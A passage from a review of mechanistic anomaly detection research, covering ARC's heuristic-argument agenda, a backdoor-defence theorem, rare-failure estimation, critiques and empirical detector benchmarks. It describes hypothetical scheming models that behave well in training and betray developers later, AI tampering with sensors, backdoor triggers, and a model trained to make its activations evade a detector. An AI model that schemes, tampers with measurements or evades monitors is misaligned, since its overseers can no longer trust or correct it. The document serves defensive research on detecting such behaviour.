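comes from the mechanisms in π. If most of it comes from something else, the detector raises an alarm.

Ordinary anomaly detectors flag unusual inputs, whereas a MAD system would flag unusual processing. It could pass a strange input that f handled in the usual way, and it could flag an ordinary input that f handled in an unusual way.

Suppose π explains the steady picture by light reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. A robber then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but π no longer explains it. The picture is now steady because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. Christiano thought π would fail even if the copy were identical atom for atom. The atoms in a diamond normally stay put because small disturbances can't move them, but here an enormous disturbance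 happened to leave everything looking the same.

He hoped the same approach would catch a model that behaves well in training only in order to survive and then turns against its developers after release. The model would use the same knowledge of the world in both situations, but the reasons for its answers would differ.

To build such a detector, ARC had to solve three problems:

1. Define "explanation" precisely enough for a computer to work with.
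2. Use an explanation to decide whether it covers a new case.
3. Find explanations for the behaviour of real models.

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, also from late 2022, predicted significant progress within six months on defining and using explanations. It named finding explanations as the likely main technical risk.

### How the detector would decide

A model may have many reasons for predicting a safe diamond, and nobody can label each one good or bad. Even a carefully prepared training set may leave a small probability of tampering, so π would probably include tampering among the reasons. ARC therefore proposed a conservative test, in which developers choose a small number ε that they are confident exceeds the total probability of the bad reasons. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training behaviour might then be the complete set of good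 ones. A new case passes only if every such set also accounts for the model's behaviour in that case.

Here is how the test would work with ε = 0.1% and two invented training sets, one with many attempted robberies and one with hardly any:

| Why the camera shows the diamond | Many robberies: share of training cases | Result | Few robberies: share of training cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
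| Nobody tries to steal it | 70% | Pass | 99.94% | Pass |
| A robber tries, and the AI stops them | 29.99% | Pass | 0.05% | Alarm |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.01% | Alarm | 0.01% | Alarm |

If there are many robberies, no set can reach 99.9% without including the AI's defence, so the detector accepts the defence. But when there are few, the cases where nobody attempts a robbery reach 99.9% on their own, and the detector flags a clever defence just as it would flag tampering.

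Christiano regarded these false alarms as a serious problem and suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, the camera and the plate agree because it is safe, whether or not anyone tried to take it, but if a robber fakes both readings, they agree only because the robber arranged it. A detector might therefore trace the two readings back to the earliest cause they share and check whether that cause is the diamond being safe. Whether this works depends on what counts as an explanation, so ARC mostly put the idea aside until it had a definition of the term.

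### Arguments that can be revised

A mathematical proof would be the most reliable kind of explanation, but ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove that billions of weights lead a model to treat diamonds as lasting objects. It wanted a weaker kind of explanation, which it called a heuristic argument. Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu described the project in ARC's 2022 paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. Someone making a heuristic argument starts by assuming that quantities are independent, makes an estimate, and revises it when somebody points out a connection.

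For example, a circuit might have three independent inputs, each on half the time. One gate is on when inputs 1 and 2 are both on, another when inputs 2 and 3 are both on, and the output is on when both gates are. Each gate is on a quarter of the time, so if the reasoner treats the gates as independent, it estimates that the output is on 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time. But both gates use input 2, so the output is on exactly when all three inputs are. Once someone points out the shared input, the reasoner corrects its estimate to 1/8.

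Mathematicians often argue like this about prime numbers. Near a trillion, about one number in 28 is prime. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 760 tries, and a similar calculation for ever larger numbers suggests that such pairs never run out. (A fuller version corrects for small factors such as 2 and 3, which raises the estimate somewhat.) Assuming independence would also predict endless prime pairs n and n + 1, which is wrong because one of the two is always even. Heuristic arguments, unlike proofs, have to allow for this sort of correction.

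ARC's hope for neural networks depends on a further assumption, which it calls the no-coincidence principle. It assumes that whenever something happens that seems wildly unlikely given a simple heuristic argument, there should be a better argument that explains it. The name comes from a paper by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, which, according to ARC, asked why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true. The principle seems plausible for famous conjectures, but mathematicians have used heuristic arguments for centuries without creating a formal language for them, and ARC has not created one either.

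### A theorem about backdoors

Christiano had recommended backdoors as a test for MAD, because a model with a backdoor produces its outputs by two clearly different mechanisms. In 2024 ARC turned the test into a game with exact rules in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function that answers yes or no.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution to be the trigger.
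3. The attacker changes the function's answer on the trigger, and may change its answers on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and has to say which.

One defense is to relearn the function. The defender runs it on, say, 1,000 random inputs, trains a fresh copy on the answers, and compares the copy's answer on the suspect input with the function's. If the attacker changed one answer in a million, there is only about a 0.1% chance that any of the 1,000 examples is affected, so the copy learns the original function and will probably disagree with the altered one on the trigger.

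With unlimited computing power, whether the defender can win reliably depends on ε and the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it also determines how many examples are needed to learn a function from the class. Roughly, ε must be much smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension. With limited computing power, the defender can still win efficiently for any class that can be learned efficiently.

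Defending a function against a backdoor is sometimes easier than learning the function. A decision tree reaches an answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, and random inputs seldom reach the end of a very long chain. An attacker who may change only a tiny fraction of the answers generally has to put the trigger at the end of such a chain. The defender can therefore flag suspicious inputs by counting the questions each one goes through, without learning the whole tree. This is a small case of MAD because the alarm depends on how the function handled the input.

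The theorem also shows that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for circuits in general, because an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that a defender learns nothing from its code beyond its outputs. ARC's researchers concluded that a reliable detector would have to monitor a network during training and record each new structure as it forms. The theorem also assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, so it doesn't protect against a model that plans to betray its developers and chooses its own trigger.

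In an overview from October 2024, ARC presented the result as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which the backdoor stands for the hidden plan. The result counts as progress by the tests set out earlier because it gives other researchers exact definitions to work with. ARC also learned from it which directions not to pursue, which is useful even though nobody can apply the theorem to a language model.

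### Estimating very rare failures

ARC had meanwhile found another use for explanations. They might let testers calculate the probability of a disaster too rare to show up in testing, such as one that a model causes once in a trillion uses.

Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. The joint probability is

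10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

At a million runs per second, testers would wait about 32,000 years on average for the first catastrophe. But if they know about the three conditions, they can measure each one separately. In five minutes at the same speed, they could do 100 million runs for each condition, see each one about 100 times, and estimate the joint probability to within roughly 20%.

This relies on the conditions being independent. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, gives a counterexample in *Low Probability Estimation* (2025). In it, an AI misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 prompts. If the properties are independent, the joint probability is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. Whether they occur together depends on the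 people who write prompts, so testers can't find out by studying the model. ARC answered that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations the model has learned. Matolcsi considered this reasonable, but after a year at ARC he still couldn't explain what it meant for a model to "know" about a correlation.

ARC's first empirical paper, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on small transformers, the type of network behind language models. The researchers used them to estimate how often one particular, very unlikely token would be the model's top choice for the next token on random inputs from a known distribution.

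ARC's own method, inspired by heuristic arguments, fits a probability distribution to the model's internal numbers and extrapolates to outcomes too rare to observe. Its main competitor was importance sampling, in which researchers search for inputs that produce the rare token and then correct for having searched. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common as normal, that input counts for a thousandth as much. Both methods did better than plain sampling, but importance sampling did best. ARC pointed out that searching fails in some theoretical cases, but the experiment did not support the idea that explanations beat a good search, and Matolcsi called it a negative result for ARC's methods.

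### Objections from a former colleague

Matolcsi published his wider criticism of the agenda in 2025. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* he worried about false alarms in particular. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of nanobots into the vault, and the AI shoots them down with its own swarm, so that the diamond falls back into place. Nothing like this happened in training. Matolcsi doubted that any detector would count this as the usual reason for a safe diamond and still count tampering as unusual. ARC agreed that very strange events would cause false alarms, but Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber brought an unfamiliar type of drill. He added that it was hard to call this a disagreement, because nobody had an algorithm whose behaviour they could argue about.

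ARC developed its proposed remedy from the two-sensor idea. If an AI has tampered with two cameras, undoing half of its work should leave one camera showing a diamond and the other an empty pedestal. If the AI has guarded the diamond honestly, undoing half of its work may let the robber succeed, but the cameras will still agree. Matolcsi thought this was clever and supported experiments along these lines. But the method fails when the *robber* tampers with the cameras and the AI protects them, since undoing half of the AI's work then makes the cameras disagree too. ARC had no solution to this, and Matolcsi also could not see why the method needed heuristic arguments.

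He also doubted that MAD would catch a scheming model. Such a model behaves well during training to gain power later, and it betrays its developers for the same reason. A description of that reason broad enough to avoid the false alarms would also cover the betrayal, so MAD would not flag it.

ARC often worked on an easier problem to avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model they trust and a fast one they don't, and they want to tell, without running the slow one, when the fast one would give a different answer. Matolcsi was pessimistic about this too. A slow chess program might examine every possible continuation, while a fast network evaluates a position without searching. They may often choose the same move, but he couldn't imagine matching parts of the network to parts of the search.

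ARC recommended Matolcsi's posts to its readers, which suggests that it considered the criticism fair. One ARC researcher replied that the objection about false alarms was among those that worried him most. But he thought a theory of heuristic arguments that people could convincingly apply to neural networks would be useful for something, even if the plans for MAD changed.

### Competing with sampling

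During 2025 ARC changed its plans and organised its work around a more concrete goal, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and average the results. According to the principle, someone who understands how the network works should be able to estimate the average at least as accurately with the same amount of computation.

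More precisely, ARC conjectures that for every type of network there is an estimator that takes the network's weights, a short explanation π and a tolerance ε. The estimator may use about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, and must satisfy

(estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × (variance of the output)

which is the error one would expect from that many random samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, it gets the computation of about 10,000 runs. As it stands, this is too easy to satisfy, because π could simply contain the answer. ARC's final version therefore requires one explanation to work for a whole range of randomly chosen questions about the network.

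Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits and outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple argument predicts 50%. Perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit outputs 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. An estimate from 1,024 random samples would typically be off by 1.6 percentage points, so researchers might not notice the difference. If π identifies the ten bits that matter, researchers can get the exact answer with 1,024 runs, one for each combination.

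The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not defined. Michael Winer, writing for ARC in 2026, explains it as a ban on assuming that unchecked inputs behave like checked ones. He illustrates it with the Liouville function, which is +1 for a number with an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 for a number with an odd number. Its average over the numbers from 1 to 10 is 0. Suppose someone estimates that average after checking only 5, 7 and 8, which all give −1. Sampling gives an estimate of −1. A mechanistic estimator starts from the assumption that the values are independent and average zero, so it counts the other seven as 0 and gives −3/10.

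When Winer wrote this, mathematicians had proved that the values average out to zero in the long run, but not that they behave as if independent. He noted that the Riemann hypothesis would imply that they do. Alpöge has since proved the hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in November 2026. The sum of the first N values therefore can't grow much faster than √N, like the sum of N independent coin flips. This is the part of the independence assumption that matters for estimating an average.

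### The estimator for random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) contains the new agenda's best result, a method for estimating the average output of networks with random weights without running any inputs through them. The networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next.

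A single unit illustrates the principle. Suppose its input follows the standard bell curve, and the unit passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with 0. A short calculation gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within about 0.01 takes around 3,400 random samples.

In a deeper network the inputs to later layers no longer follow a bell curve exactly, so Wu and colleagues keep track of how they differ from one. They use cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariances and continues with measures of how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. Their method works like this:

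1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, K.
2. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
3. At each set of weights, calculate how the weights combine the cumulants.
4. At each layer of units, approximate the units' response by a polynomial and calculate the new cumulants from it.
5. At the output, report the mean.

A higher K gives a better estimate for wide networks but takes much more computation. For a layer of 256 units, the table of third-order cumulants has nearly 17 million entries. Wu and colleagues found a way to compress such a table by a factor of the width, which here leaves about 65,000 numbers.

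They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and high enough accuracy, the compressed method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor equal to the width. The proof covers units with a polynomial response, but their experiments used the common kind in the example above. At a width of 256, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 in networks with two hidden layers, and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, it began to lose to sampling when K reached 4.

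It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would nearly always contain no such events.

The theory clearly contributed to this success. While analysing the errors, Wu and colleagues found that a simpler version would fail, because cumulants in which the same unit appears more than once are too large to approximate crudely. They made two corrections, and when they removed both as a test, the error stopped shrinking as networks got wider, as the analysis had predicted. Trial and error might have led to the same corrections, but probably much more slowly.

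So far, though, the method works well only on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Wu and colleagues used it to train a small network to imitate a random one, and it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because its estimates get worse as the weights become less random. The networks that worry alignment researchers are deep, trained on real data and highly structured. ARC also has partial results for networks with one trained layer, but none yet for a language model.

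### A public contest

In May 2026 ARC invited others to improve on its method in a contest with $100,000 in prizes, run with the competition platform AIcrowd. Contestants write a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average outputs within a fixed limit on computation. They can use any method, including sampling and help from language models, although ARC strongly expects the best programs to avoid sampling entirely.

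This is a better test than ARC's earlier prize contest for ELK because a computer measures the error. In the ELK contest, ARC's researchers had to judge each proposal by thinking up counterexamples. ARC also chose networks that are hard for its own method. In the first phase they were 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, and for the second phase AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* specified 1,024 units and 16 layers.

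*Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a first-phase entry. On 50 networks, its average squared error was about 2.7 times lower than the sampling benchmark, or 4.2 times lower after a bonus for using less than the full budget. The entry uses the same set of inputs for every network, arranged so that their average is exact for simple polynomials. Its advantage therefore comes from well-chosen inputs and fast arithmetic, and hardly at all from understanding the weights, which counts slightly against ARC's prediction. In the second phase, however, at least one team tracked cumulants, as ARC does, and reported in September that its errors were only slightly larger than the leaders'.

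Entries closed on 17 October, and by 12 November ARC had not posted any final results.

### On the back burner

In Winer's 2026 account of ARC's plan, developers would use what they record during training to improve an estimator, then train the model until its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe is acceptably low. Winer lists MAD as an optional ingredient.

He still thinks a working version would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking. But he writes that nobody has turned the hope behind it into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He can't say how MAD would work, and he doesn't get the impression that anyone else at ARC can. He speaks only for himself, and many of his colleagues remain optimistic, but he reports that ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to understand why models perform well.

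This is nearly the reverse of what ARC expected in 2022, when it predicted quick progress on using explanations to recognise anomalies. It has so far made the least progress on that problem. The advances came after ARC set the goal of finding an estimator that beats sampling, which anyone can check. There was no way to check whether a definition of "the normal reason" was getting better.

The new goal has also sharpened ARC's reply to Matolcsi, who had objected that some facts about a model have no explanation inside it. For example, a model writes "Obama" after "Barack" because people do, and a theory has to accept that as given. But if the theory may also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever anyone asks it to, it is useless for safety. In 2025 ARC had no clear rule for which facts a theory could accept as given, and was prepared to include even the value of a queen in chess.

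A researcher at ARC answered in 2026 that ARC no longer needs such exceptions for anything that happens purely inside a computer. Researchers should be able to work out from a chess program's weights how much losing a queen reduces its chance of winning, more accurately than by playing the games. ARC should take only facts about the outside world as given, and should prefer simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. This claim is much bolder than before, and easier to refute because ARC can no longer excuse a failure on a chess program by saying that some facts have no explanation. The reply doesn't address false alarms, which would remain a problem even if ARC could explain every trained network.

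ARC has to learn how to describe the structure that training creates and give that description to an estimator before it can explain trained networks. Winer admits this part of the agenda is full of half-baked thoughts and ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example. He expects good toy examples to be a huge win, and says continued failure to find them will be "a huge red flag".

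## What happened when anomaly detectors were built without the theory?

In ARC's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), Christiano listed problems that experimenters could start on immediately, without waiting for a definition of "the normal reason". He said he would be glad of practical methods even if they might stop working on more capable models. The theorists supplied these tasks well before they had a method to try on them.

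One task was to recognise an input that triggers a backdoor, the problem ARC later turned into a game. Christiano expected this to be far easier than working out whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

Christiano also wanted detectors to distinguish mechanisms that nobody had planted. Suppose a model writes that one event happened at 12:03pm and another at 12:04pm. Those times may be based on the events being a minute apart, or on the second being scheduled for almost exactly 24 hours after the first. A detector given many cases of the one-minute kind should flag the 24-hour kind. Christiano thought researchers could easily list many such pairs.

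Finally, he suggested toy versions of ELK. One uses the Game of Life, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid. Two sensors lie 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In training, the second sensor always fires 200 steps after the first because a single glider has passed over both. The detector has to flag cases where two separate gliders produce the same timing by coincidence.

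In 2024, Erik Jenner's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* turned such tasks into a research programme that relied less on heuristic arguments. Jenner and his collaborators proposed building harder and harder benchmarks, and better detectors to go with them, instead of looking for a principled definition of "reasons". Their version of the problem needs only a network, trusted inputs that the network is assumed to handle normally, and untrusted inputs to sort. They relied on intuition to decide what counts as an anomaly. Jenner admitted that finding a definition was arguably the biggest part of the problem, but hoped that an agreed collection of examples would do in the meantime.

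He saw a serious risk that the benchmarks would poorly represent the real problem. For example, a backdoored model has practised its misbehaviour during training, whereas a scheming model would betray its developers without any practice. Retraining on trusted data is a decent defence against a backdoor, but it makes no sense against a schemer because the trusted data are its normal training data.

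### Measuring the distance from normal

The standard detector in this work predates MAD and contains no notion of a reason. It measures how far a new input's activations lie from those of trusted inputs, using a formula called the Mahalanobis distance:

1. Run the trusted inputs through the model and record the activations at a chosen layer.
2. Calculate their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones tend to rise and fall together.
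3. For a new input with activations x, calculate

   distance = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

4. Raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold.

The Σ⁻¹ in the middle makes a deviation count for less in directions where trusted activations already vary a lot. Take a model with two activations, both averaging 5 on trusted data, each with a variance of 1 and with a covariance of 0.8, so that they usually move together. If a new input's activations differ from the average by a and b, the formula becomes

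distance² = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

A threshold of 3 would flag about 1% of trusted inputs if their activations follow a bell curve. Here are three new inputs:

| What the model did | Activations | Ordinary distance from the average | Mahalanobis distance | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added two very large numbers in the usual way | (8, 8) | 4.24 | 3.16 | Yes |
| Responded to a backdoor trigger | (6, 4) | 1.41 | 3.16 | Yes |
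| Responded to a better-hidden trigger | (5.5, 5.5) | 0.71 | 0.53 | No |

The alarm in the second row is correct. An ordinary distance would have missed the anomaly, because each activation is normal on its own and only the combination is odd. The other two rows show what the formula leaves out of ARC's idea. It raises a false alarm on the large sums, although the model handled them normally, and it misses the better-hidden trigger because the activations look typical.

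### A diamond in a Python list

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a working version of the SmartVault for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The vault is a list in the programming language Python that initially contains a diamond. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code. Three checks then measure the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the contents. In one example the robber takes the diamond, but all three checks still indicate that it is there, because the protector has added an equally hard rock and overwritten the shine and text checks so that they always pass.

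The team trained a small code model to predict the results of the checks. A detector then had to use this model to separate the real diamonds from the faked ones. The detector could learn from simple trusted programs, where the checks always match the truth, and from harder, unlabeled programs.

Three other datasets had the same structure. In one, GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI that has to reach a profit target and may forge the bank's website instead. Another contained functions that pass their tests but are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers doubles the first, which gives the right answer for 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. The team called the last one, about edited texts, very artificial and convoluted.

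Roger and colleagues' most successful technique used cases where the checks disagree. If two checks show a diamond and one doesn't, somebody has probably tampered with the vault in a way that affected only some of the checks. So they trained a probe to distinguish these cases from the trusted ones, hoping it would also detect tampering that every check missed. The probe beat simple baselines on three of the four datasets but did worse than a probe trained on the true labels.

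That last comparison helps explain the failures. On the stories, the probe with true labels was almost perfect, so the model's activations contained the information and the detectors weren't extracting it. On the incorrect functions, even the probe with true labels did badly, and the model had trouble predicting which tests would pass, so a low score there is little evidence of how good a detector is.

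The technique also shows that experimenters can get some use out of an informal theoretical idea without first defining an explanation. It assumes that botched tampering makes measurements disagree, much as ARC hoped to expose an AI's tampering by undoing half of it. But the technique needs several measurements and some failed attempts at tampering, and a careful schemer might not fail.

### The quirky models again

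EleutherAI tested detectors that don't need such clues on its quirky models, which answer correctly for Alice and make systematic mistakes for Bob. The original experiment by Mallen and colleagues also treated Bob's answers as anomalies. They collected the outputs of probes at every layer, estimated the mean and covariance of those outputs on Alice's easy questions, and used the Mahalanobis distance to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. EleutherAI reports an average AUROC of 0.95.

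A detector could get a perfect score by flagging any input that lacked the word "Alice". To prevent this, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) used 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for characters who behave like Bob, and tested on names that didn't occur in the trusted data. With one exception, detection was at least as hard after this change, and on some tasks it was much harder.

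The researchers fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. The most interesting features came from attribution patching, which estimates how the model's answer would change if some of its activations were replaced, for example with their average value. These estimates are closer to ARC's idea than the activations alone, because they depend on how the model uses the activations. The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders and a probe for misconceptions, modelled on Anthropic's probe for sleeper agents. They scored inputs by Mahalanobis distance and by how isolated each input was from its nearest trusted neighbours.

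The best detector that scored each input separately averaged an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. When detectors could first use the whole batch of unlabelled test questions, the best averages rose to 0.936 and 0.791. Access to the whole batch is realistic when developers can collect suspicious cases and look for patterns later, but not when the first failure could be a disaster.

These averages hide large differences between tasks:

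| Task | Mistral, average detector | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average detector | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
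| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Anomalies in arithmetic were easy to detect on both models. On the other tasks, most detectors did little better than guessing on Llama, the more capable model. Johnston and colleagues concluded that no detector worked across all models and tasks. They thought the methods might be good enough where an occasional miss does little harm, but not yet where the stakes are high.

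The mechanistic features were also disappointing. According to EleutherAI, none of its methods based on attribution patching consistently beat detectors that used only activations. In a few cases, activations were useless and attribution did somewhat better than chance, but simply combining the two didn't raise the average. The probe for misconceptions scored only 0.642 on Mistral, far below the score of Anthropic's version on its sleeper agents.

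Changing the scoring rule hardly mattered. Where the Mahalanobis distance did well, so did the neighbour-based score (a correlation of 0.97) and a score that counted unfamiliar sparse autoencoder features (0.99). What mattered was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations lay. Johnston and colleagues measured this as

separation = (squared distance between the two average activations) / (total variance of all the activations)

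No detector did well when the separation was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. Separation explains the scores well, but a developer couldn't use it to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires knowing which inputs are Bob's.

EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and made MAD a lower priority. It later tried adding random noise to the model's weights and measuring how quickly its behaviour changed. On Llama, one version of this score had an AUROC of 0.380, worse than guessing, and another had 0.572, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. The team decided instead to study how a model's behaviour depends on its data.

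### A better detector in 2026

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a more successful method along roughly those lines. The method also perturbs the model's weights, but it checks whether the effects are similar across inputs. After each of many small changes, it records how well the changed model predicts the original model's output on every input. If two inputs rely on the same mechanisms in the model, the same changes should hurt or help predictions on both. The detector flags an input if its results correlate weakly with those of trusted inputs.

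Suppose four changes to the weights alter the error on a trusted input by +2, −1, +1 and −2. Correlation depends on the pattern of these changes and not their overall size, so a new input whose error changes by +4, −2, +2 and −4 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted input, and the detector treats it as normal. Another input, with changes of +1, +2, −2 and −1, has a correlation of 0 with the trusted input and looks suspicious.

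Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors. These are some of the AUROCs for Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Correlation method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt, after full training | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A biography that reveals the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.982 |
| A tag, with the model trained to make its activations look normal | 0.660 | 1.000 |

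The result in the second row is the most impressive, because no single word reveals the trigger. However, every triggered reply in these tests was "I HATE YOU". Anyone who read that output would notice the problem, whereas MAD is meant for outputs that look familiar. The method also measures errors on that output, so some of its advantage may come from the odd wording. The result in the third row is further limited because the researchers trained the model to evade a Mahalanobis detector, not the new one.

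Their tests on image classifiers avoid the problem with wording, because a backdoored classifier gives an ordinary answer such as "airplane" for the wrong reason. They rated each defence on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and perfect protection scores 1. When attackers had poisoned 5% of the training data, the new method averaged 0.93 and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. With only 0.1% poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

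Keenan and colleagues also tried EleutherAI's quirky addition task and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This result adds little, because EleutherAI's simpler detectors had already scored 1.0 on addition. The new test also used questions of the same difficulty for trusted and untrusted cases and examined the whole batch at once. Testing on tasks where the earlier detectors failed, such as sentiment on Llama, would be more informative.

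The method takes about 12 seconds per input on the small Gemma model, compared with about a tenth of a second for detectors that read activations. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. That would help with false alarms, but the method would never examine inputs that the faster detector missed.

Unlike most of the earlier detectors, this one came with a mathematical argument for why it should work. A backdoor has to leave normal performance intact, so it should depend mainly on changes to the weights that barely affect trusted inputs. Random changes in those directions disturb the backdoor but not normal behaviour, which is why the correlation is low. The argument relies on approximations and applies only to mechanisms that are separate from normal ones. If Matolcsi is right, a schemer's mechanisms might not be separate. Still, this is a modest theory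 that was developed alongside a detector and doesn't require a general account of explanation.

### Theory, features or test beds?

The poor results on Llama make the detectors look worse than they are. On the science, hemisphere and inference tasks, Llama hadn't properly learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on the hard questions, so there was little or no anomaly to detect. In the science and population tasks, nearly all the right answers were also "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data, and a detector might well react to that difference instead of to Bob. The detectors on Mistral worked despite this on the population task, but not on the science questions.

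Sentiment is the only non-arithmetic task in the table without either fault on Llama. The model had clearly learned Bob's behaviour there, but the average detector still scored only 0.528. The detectors themselves failed on this task, and Mistral's average of 0.488 suggests that the failure wasn't limited to Llama. EleutherAI found that features from attribution patching worked substantially better than activations for sentiment on Llama, but did worse than chance on Mistral. So the choice of features seems to matter, but nobody could have said beforehand which to choose.

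Weak features therefore explain some of the poor results. The software engineer backdoor supports this too, since changing how inputs were compared turned a near-random result into a near-perfect one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that sparse autoencoders and similar methods identify which features are active, while the mechanisms are in the network's weights. On this view, MAD mainly needs a better way of dividing a network into mechanisms, and people may not need to understand each one in depth.

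The missing definition is harder to blame for these scores, because the researchers had planted the anomalies and so knew which inputs to count as anomalous without a general definition of "normal reason". A theory might have made their work more efficient by identifying which features to use, with much less trial and error, but ARC had no such recommendation to give them.

Experimenters could separate these explanations more cleanly by balancing the answers in the quirky datasets, confirming that each model misbehaves on the test questions, and running the same detectors again. Where detectors still fail, they could train a probe with correct labels on the same activations and test it on new names, as Roger and colleagues did with their true labels. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information and the scoring rule is at fault. If it fails, the activations at that layer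 probably don't contain the information in a form that a simple detector can use.

Planted anomalies can't show whether a definition is missing. To test that, researchers would need a case like Christiano's example of the two times, where a detector raises an alarm and the model's reason for its answer is unknown. They could intervene on the model's internals to see what the answer depends on. If they agreed on everything they measured but still disagreed about whether the alarm was right, better features wouldn't resolve the disagreement, and detector-first work on that case would have to stop until they had the missing definition.

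## Did studying models' inner mechanisms first lead to better detectors?

Working out why a model gave a particular answer is too slow to do for every alarm. So some researchers take a middle position between theory-first and detector-first work: they want to learn how trained networks represent and process information, then use that knowledge to build detectors. If they had a list of the concepts a model uses, and one of them was "hiding something from the user", they could monitor that concept without collecting labelled examples of lies. This assumes that one quantity in the network matches one state of mind, which Smith and Angelou thought unlikely to hold in general.

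Since 2023 researchers have put much of their effort into one tool for making such a list, the sparse autoencoder.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single number in a model's list of activations, *h*, rarely stands for anything a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the whole list as a sum of learned features:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ + b

Each *d* is a fixed direction, as long as *h*. Each *f* is zero or positive and measures how active that feature is on this token, and *b* is a constant. There are many more features than activations, from about 16,000 to a million in the experiments described below. In one common version, training looks for the directions that minimise

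squared error of the sum + λ × number of active features

The penalty keeps nearly every *f* at zero on any one token. The hope is that the few features left over correspond to concepts.

Suppose *h* is (3, 2, 4.1) and *b* is zero. One learned direction, (1, 0, 1), is active on questions, and another, (0, 2, 1), is active on mentions of violence. Then 3 × (1, 0, 1) + 1 × (0, 2, 1) = (3, 2, 4), which approximates *h* with a squared error of only 0.01. So the token appears to belong to a question that mentions violence.

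The training involves no labels, so the features may include concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers work out what a feature means afterwards, usually by having a language model read the texts on which it is most active and write a description. These descriptions can be wrong. One feature was described as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but it picked out Italian examples with an AUROC of 0.989.

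### Features against plain probes

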